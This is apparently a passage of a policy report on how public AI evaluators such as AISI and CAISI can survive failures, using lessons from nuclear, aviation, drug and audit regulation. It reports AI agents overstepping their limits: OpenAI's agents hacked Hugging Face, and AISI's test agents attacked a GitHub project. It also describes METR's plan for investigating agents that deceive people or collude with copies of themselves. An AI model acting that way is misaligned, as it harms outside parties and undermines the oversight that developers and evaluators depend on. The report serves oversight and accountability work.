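Opponents will quote any failure rate a program publishes, and officials who fear failure may respond by backing only safe projects, which would defeat the purpose of a program meant to take risks. A published rate can guard against this if officials also treat too few failures as a warning. Suppose a loan office expects 10 percent of its borrowers to default, but none of its 30 borrowers does. Either the office was very lucky, or it lent to companies that banks would have served anyway. A minimum expected loss would have forced the Energy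 Department to explain why it lost so little in a program allowed to take large risks.

An overcautious evaluator might avoid the most capable agents or write findings too vague to be wrong. To prevent this, it could commit to spending a fixed share of its time on the hardest tests. Officials could fill that quota with badly chosen work, so an outside reviewer would have to judge whether the risks were worth taking.

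### Making narrow claims

An evaluator can reduce the risk of false assurance by stating with every finding which version of the model it tested, when, with what access, and what it did not examine. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its account of the Hugging Face hack, opens with such a statement. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI for six days and looked mostly at events between July 7 and July 13. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore see that the investigators did not clear OpenAI's agents of misbehavior in other weeks.

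Claims about a model also go out of date as its developer changes it or gives it new tools. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for detecting misaligned AI than the usual single assessment when a model goes on sale.

Developers that cite a test may leave out its limits, so an evaluator could require them to print the limits beside any mention of it. The FDA similarly requires prescription drug advertisements to present the main risks along with the benefits. But the FDA has legal powers over drug companies, whereas a developer that dislikes the condition could refuse to share its models with AISI or CAISI.

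Ministers usually want to know whether a model is safe, so a page listing what an evaluation didn't cover may seem evasive to them. Nobody appears to have tested whether narrow claims protect an evaluator after something goes wrong. But narrow claims take little effort to make, and a broad claim is hard to defend after a disaster.

### Separating the promoter from the inspector

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. According to NRC's *History*, a page by the agency that later took over the regulation, the AEC tried to protect the public without regulating so heavily that it would hold the industry back. Critics came to see the double role as a conflict of interest.

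President Gerald Ford signed a law to break up the AEC on October 11, 1974. The following January, its safety work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its work on weapons and on promoting nuclear power went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived efforts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

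The NRC faced its first serious accident within about two months of opening. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire knocked out several safety systems, but operators shut the reactors down safely. Four years later, the NRC also survived the accident at Three Mile Island, a plant it regulated.

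The NRC (2014) credits the split with ensuring credible oversight of the industry, but the split created the NRC, so its favorable view is unsurprising. The commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed after Three Mile Island was more critical, finding that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the agency. The NRC's first staff had come largely from the AEC, and moving them to a new agency had not quickly changed their habits.

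The 1974 law did not put the government's nuclear weapons plants under the NRC, so they offer a comparison with the plants it did regulate. The Department of Energy was responsible for both running the weapons plants and overseeing their safety. In 1989 the FBI raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Japan's nuclear regulator, which had the same conflict of interest, also did badly. Both cases support separate safety oversight, but secrecy and Cold War pressure would have made the weapons plants hard to supervise under any arrangement.

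Public AI evaluators have the worse of these two arrangements. AISI belongs to the department that promotes Britain's AI industry, and CAISI to the one that promotes American business. Moving them out would give them a reason to be too strict, because an inspector is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for useful products. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI evaluator outside the department might also lose influence with ministers, a serious loss for a body without legal powers.

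### Investigators from outside

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes and other transport accidents. Congress made it independent of the Transportation Department in 1975. It can demand evidence, and airlines must preserve wreckage and records for it, but it cannot write or enforce safety rules. The law bars anyone from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the board can look for causes without deciding who pays.

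On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. By March, the National Transportation Safety Board had found that the design of the local airspace was an intolerable risk and issued urgent recommendations, which the transportation secretary acted on at once. The board held 33 hours of hearings that summer and finished its investigation around the first anniversary of the crash. Its chairwoman blamed inaction by government agencies, among other failures, according to Bloomberg Law's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal 2025 Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). Investigators employed by one of those agencies would have found it harder to assign that blame.

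The final report had 74 findings and 50 recommendations, but Congress did not have to accept any of them. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) complained that a House bill left out many of its recommendations, including a requirement for a collision-warning technology. The NTSB (2026) later acknowledged that by late March the bill's sponsors had taken its technical advice and revised the text. The board's influence rests largely on its reputation, which a new AI investigator would not yet have.

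METR wants something similar for AI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes a plan that METR published on July 28, 2026, the day AISI detected its own incident. Companies would log every case of an agent acting against its users' or developers' intentions, and outsiders would investigate the worst or at least review the investigation. They would first establish the facts:

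- which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were running;
- how the agent's reasoning changed as the incident went on;
- whether it deceived people or worked with other copies of itself;
- whether it would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

Investigators would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove it. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. They might also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests releasing narrower findings earlier.

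The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. It lasted six days rather than weeks or months, and the investigators could not run the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had taken it out of use. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want Congress to create a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). Investigations would open only on clear triggers and cover only the incident, and the law would protect some trade secrets. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy groups has separately asked the administration for an independent investigation with outside auditors.

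Outside investigators also protect a program, or a developer, from a hasty verdict. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers who have investigated alarming AI behavior have mostly found benign explanations. A legislator who reacts to the first headline may therefore blame the wrong cause.

AISI's planned review would not be fully independent either, because METR, the reviewer, already works with AISI. That does not make METR's judgment unreliable, but it would be a reason to add a reviewer with no such ties.

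A board like the NTSB is expensive. The NTSB requested $145 million and the equivalent of 445 full-time staff for fiscal 2026 (*Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request*, 2025), while CAISI gets $10 million. An AI board would have fewer cases at first and could be much smaller. Openness also has risks. People recently used AI to reconstruct cockpit audio from images of sound data in the NTSB's public files, and the board temporarily took down the files of all its investigations, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*. Publishing transcripts of an AI agent breaking into computers could be more dangerous.

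The stronger argument for an outside investigation is that outsiders are more likely to find that a program should not continue unchanged, as the Japanese parliament's commission did after Fukushima. It is not clear that an outside investigation helps a program survive, since Apollo and the polio vaccine recovered without one.

### Stopping only the affected work

A stop should cover everything that shares the suspected cause and nothing else. The FDA's clinical holds on gene therapy worked this way and let unrelated trials continue. A program can list in advance which tests share software, staff, instructions or internet settings, so nobody has to work this out during an emergency.

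Governments already write such lists for other purposes. When Congress let the NRC's funding lapse, the agency stopped normal operations but continued its critical health and safety work under a plan approved beforehand, according to a notice on the agency's web page for Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission*.

How sure officials must be before they stop other work depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a pause costs £1 million a week. If other tests share the cause, there is a 30 percent chance of a second incident that week, and it would do £20 million of damage. With p as the probability that they share the cause, carrying on has an expected cost of

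p × 0.30 × £20 million = p × £6 million.

Pausing the other projects is worthwhile when p, the chance that the checks are broken, is above one-sixth, or about 17 percent. The observer who put that chance at 47 percent should therefore pause them until an inquiry traces the failure to something specific to the project that failed.

The polio program stopped every company's vaccine and then cleared the factories one by one. Stopping only the work thought to be affected is less disruptive, but it can miss a fault that other sites share, and officials under pressure have an incentive to define the affected work too narrowly. The power to widen a stop should therefore belong to the investigator, not the program's managers.

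### Telling the public by a fixed date

When managers choose when to disclose a failure, outsiders cannot tell whether silence means nothing happened. A fixed deadline removes that choice. American reactor operators must notify the NRC of an emergency within an hour and of many lesser events within four or eight hours, and the NRC posts the notices online. California's AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

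A deadline helps only if someone checks that it is met, which the NIH failed to do with gene therapy's safety reports. If the deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, an organization can gain time by not looking for one, so the rule should also require organizations to monitor tests as they run. OpenAI took at least a week after its agents first misbehaved to realize that its own models had hacked Hugging Face.

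Fear of lawsuits is another obstacle. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, companies have been unwilling to share their own reports, and documenting harm exposes them to claims for damages. One possible solution is to require reports of only the worst events. Jeanmarie, a supporter of a federal database quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, suggests requiring reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological or nuclear threats, while keeping reports of near misses voluntary. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a bill from June that would require developers to report serious failures to the federal government.

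These rules mostly concern developers, but evaluators need them too. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. METR disclosed the incidents voluntarily, but a body that holds companies' secrets should not be free to decide how many months to wait before doing so.

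Early reports contain mistakes, and critics may treat later corrections as a cover-up. Publishing the bare facts first and the causes later reduces this problem. People at risk should hear about the failure before the public does. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub, the site where its agents had attacked a software project. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to warn affected users.

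### Several funders and evaluators

A program with one funder can lose all its money in one vote, and a government that relies on one evaluator has nobody else to check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit and oversee private AI auditors. Fees from developers who opted in would fund the system. The clearinghouse would assign auditors to developers, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

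Part of this already has support in Congress. In July 2026, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed independent security audits of the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters (2026). That bill would determine who is qualified to audit. The clearinghouse plan also covers who chooses the auditors and who pays them.

Those auditing details have the strongest evidence in this field, though it comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required industrial plants to hire their own environmental auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a randomized trial in which some plants were instead assigned an auditor at random. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked a sample of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution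 just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then cut pollution.

The trial changed the assignment, the payment and the rechecking together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Factory smoke is also easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model. Gujarat's plants had to be audited, while the clearinghouse would rely on developers opting in. If the largest developers left, it would lose their fees.

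A second evaluator is useful only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that each of two evaluators misses 20 percent of serious faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent, of the time. Now suppose a shared blind spot makes both miss 10 percent of faults. Each must then miss about 11 percent of the remainder for its total to stay at 20 percent, so the chance that both miss is

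0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² ≈ 0.11.

The second evaluator still helps, but almost three times as many faults get past both. Evaluators that use the same testing software or hire from the same few companies are likely to share blind spots. Each extra evaluator also gives thieves another place to steal unreleased models from, and small evaluators may not be able to afford good security.

### A basis in law, and a way to close

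AISI has no statutory basis, so a minister could close it without a vote. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers and members of Parliament called for one at an event in September. A statute could give the institute duties, a guaranteed right to publish, and the power to require access to models. When AISI lost its access in September, the power to require it would have mattered more than protection from closure.

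American experience suggests that a statute makes a program harder to close. Congress refused the first Trump administration's request to close the energy loan program, though it had earlier closed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which was also statutory. A statute doesn't guarantee money either, and the NRC's funding lapsed.

Independent agencies may not guarantee neutral oversight. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will further weaken neutral oversight by independent agencies. One of these, *Slaughter*, concerns the president's power to remove the agencies' members. Partly for this reason, the Federation wants the government to supervise private auditors instead of doing all the audits itself.

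Legal protection could keep a program running after it stops being useful, because staff and contractors will defend their jobs and legislators may fear the blame for closing a safety body shortly before an accident. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by writing stopping rules before a large trial begins. A committee outside the research team reviews the results partway through and recommends stopping if the harm or benefit passes a set limit. The swine flu campaign had no comparable rules or committee.

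An evaluator's closure criteria could work the same way. The legislature would have to vote on the evaluator's future if, for example, leading developers had stopped giving it access for a year, no developer had changed anything because of its findings for two years, or another body was doing the same work better. Too many missed faults would also trigger a vote. If the evaluator announces a 2 percent miss rate and tests 75 models, the chance of five or more misses is about 2 percent if the announced rate is right, and about 88 percent if the true rate is 10 percent. Five known misses would therefore be strong evidence that the announced rate was wrong.

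They would not show that closure was right, since all five could come from one blind spot that better tests would remove. The criteria should trigger a vote and a published review by the legislature's auditors, not automatic closure. A fixed expiry date is simpler but works badly, because it lets opponents end a good program by doing nothing.

### A plan for a public evaluator

The table applies these choices to the kinds of failure an evaluator is likely to face. The deadlines are judgments, and no study has shown that seven days is better than ten.

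| Kind of failure | Trigger | Who investigates | What stops | What continues | When the public is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test attacks outsiders | Any unapproved action on an outside system | Independent accident investigators | All tests with the same tools or internet settings | Tests on isolated machines | Victims the same day; the public within 7 days |
| A thief takes models or test records | Signs that an intruder reached restricted files | The national cybersecurity agency and an outside reviewer | Work on systems that share accounts or passwords | Work on separate systems | Developers within 24 hours; the public within 30 days |
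| A model the evaluator tested does serious harm | A death or a major disruption linked to the model | Independent accident investigators | Use of the tests that missed the fault | Other tests, with a warning about shared blind spots | Within 2 days, what the evaluator tested and what it didn't |
| A faulty test raises a false alarm | A second evaluator cannot reproduce the result | The second evaluator | Decisions that rely on that test | Other tests | A correction within 7 days |
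| Officials change or block a finding | A staff complaint, or a report past its publication date | The legislature's auditors | That office's control over reports | All testing | Within 14 days, that a dispute exists |

AISI's response in July would have met much of the top row, and AISI also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. The main departure from the plan was that the outside investigation did not start automatically.

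The row for serious harm would be the hardest to follow. While the news was still about the victims, the evaluator would have to admit that it had tested the model, and its lawyers would probably advise waiting. If a statute required this admission, that advice would be irrelevant. The row on interference depends on staff being willing to complain, so the law would have to protect them from being dismissed for complaining.

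### How strong the evidence is

The ranking orders the choices by the strength of the evidence that each has worked somewhere, strongest first. It does not measure how useful they would be for AI.

| Rank | Design choice | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral assignment and payment of evaluators | A randomized trial with pollution auditors | Plants could not opt out, and developers could |
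| 2 | Stops limited to the affected work | Gene therapy holds in 2000, 2003 and 2025 | Nobody can compare them with a wider ban |
| 3 | Reserves for expected losses | Fewer lawsuits after vaccine compensation began | Loan reserves did not prevent political attacks |
| 4 | Outside investigation | A long record in aviation | Apollo and the polio program recovered without it |
| 5 | Separating promoter from inspector | The NRC outlasted Three Mile Island; Japan's combined system failed | The cases differ in many other ways |
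| 6 | A basis in statute | The loan program and the NRC survived attempts to close them | Congress closed other statutory bodies |
| 7 | Fixed disclosure deadlines | Late reports damaged gene therapy | AISI chose its own date, so no case here tests a deadline |
| 8 | Narrow claims | Analogy with drug advertising | No direct test |
| 9 | Closure criteria | Analogy with clinical trials | No direct test |

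Only analogy supports making narrow claims, setting closure criteria and announcing a miss rate, but holding money in reserve has support beyond analogy. For public AI evaluators, even the higher-ranked measures rely on evidence from other fields, except for AISI's experience and METR's investigation at OpenAI.

A low-ranked measure can still be worth starting now. An evaluator can start making narrow claims tomorrow at almost no cost, and loses little if they don't help. An accident board or a new statute needs money and a parliamentary majority, which are easier to get just after a failure, when people are least able to judge calmly what the failure meant.
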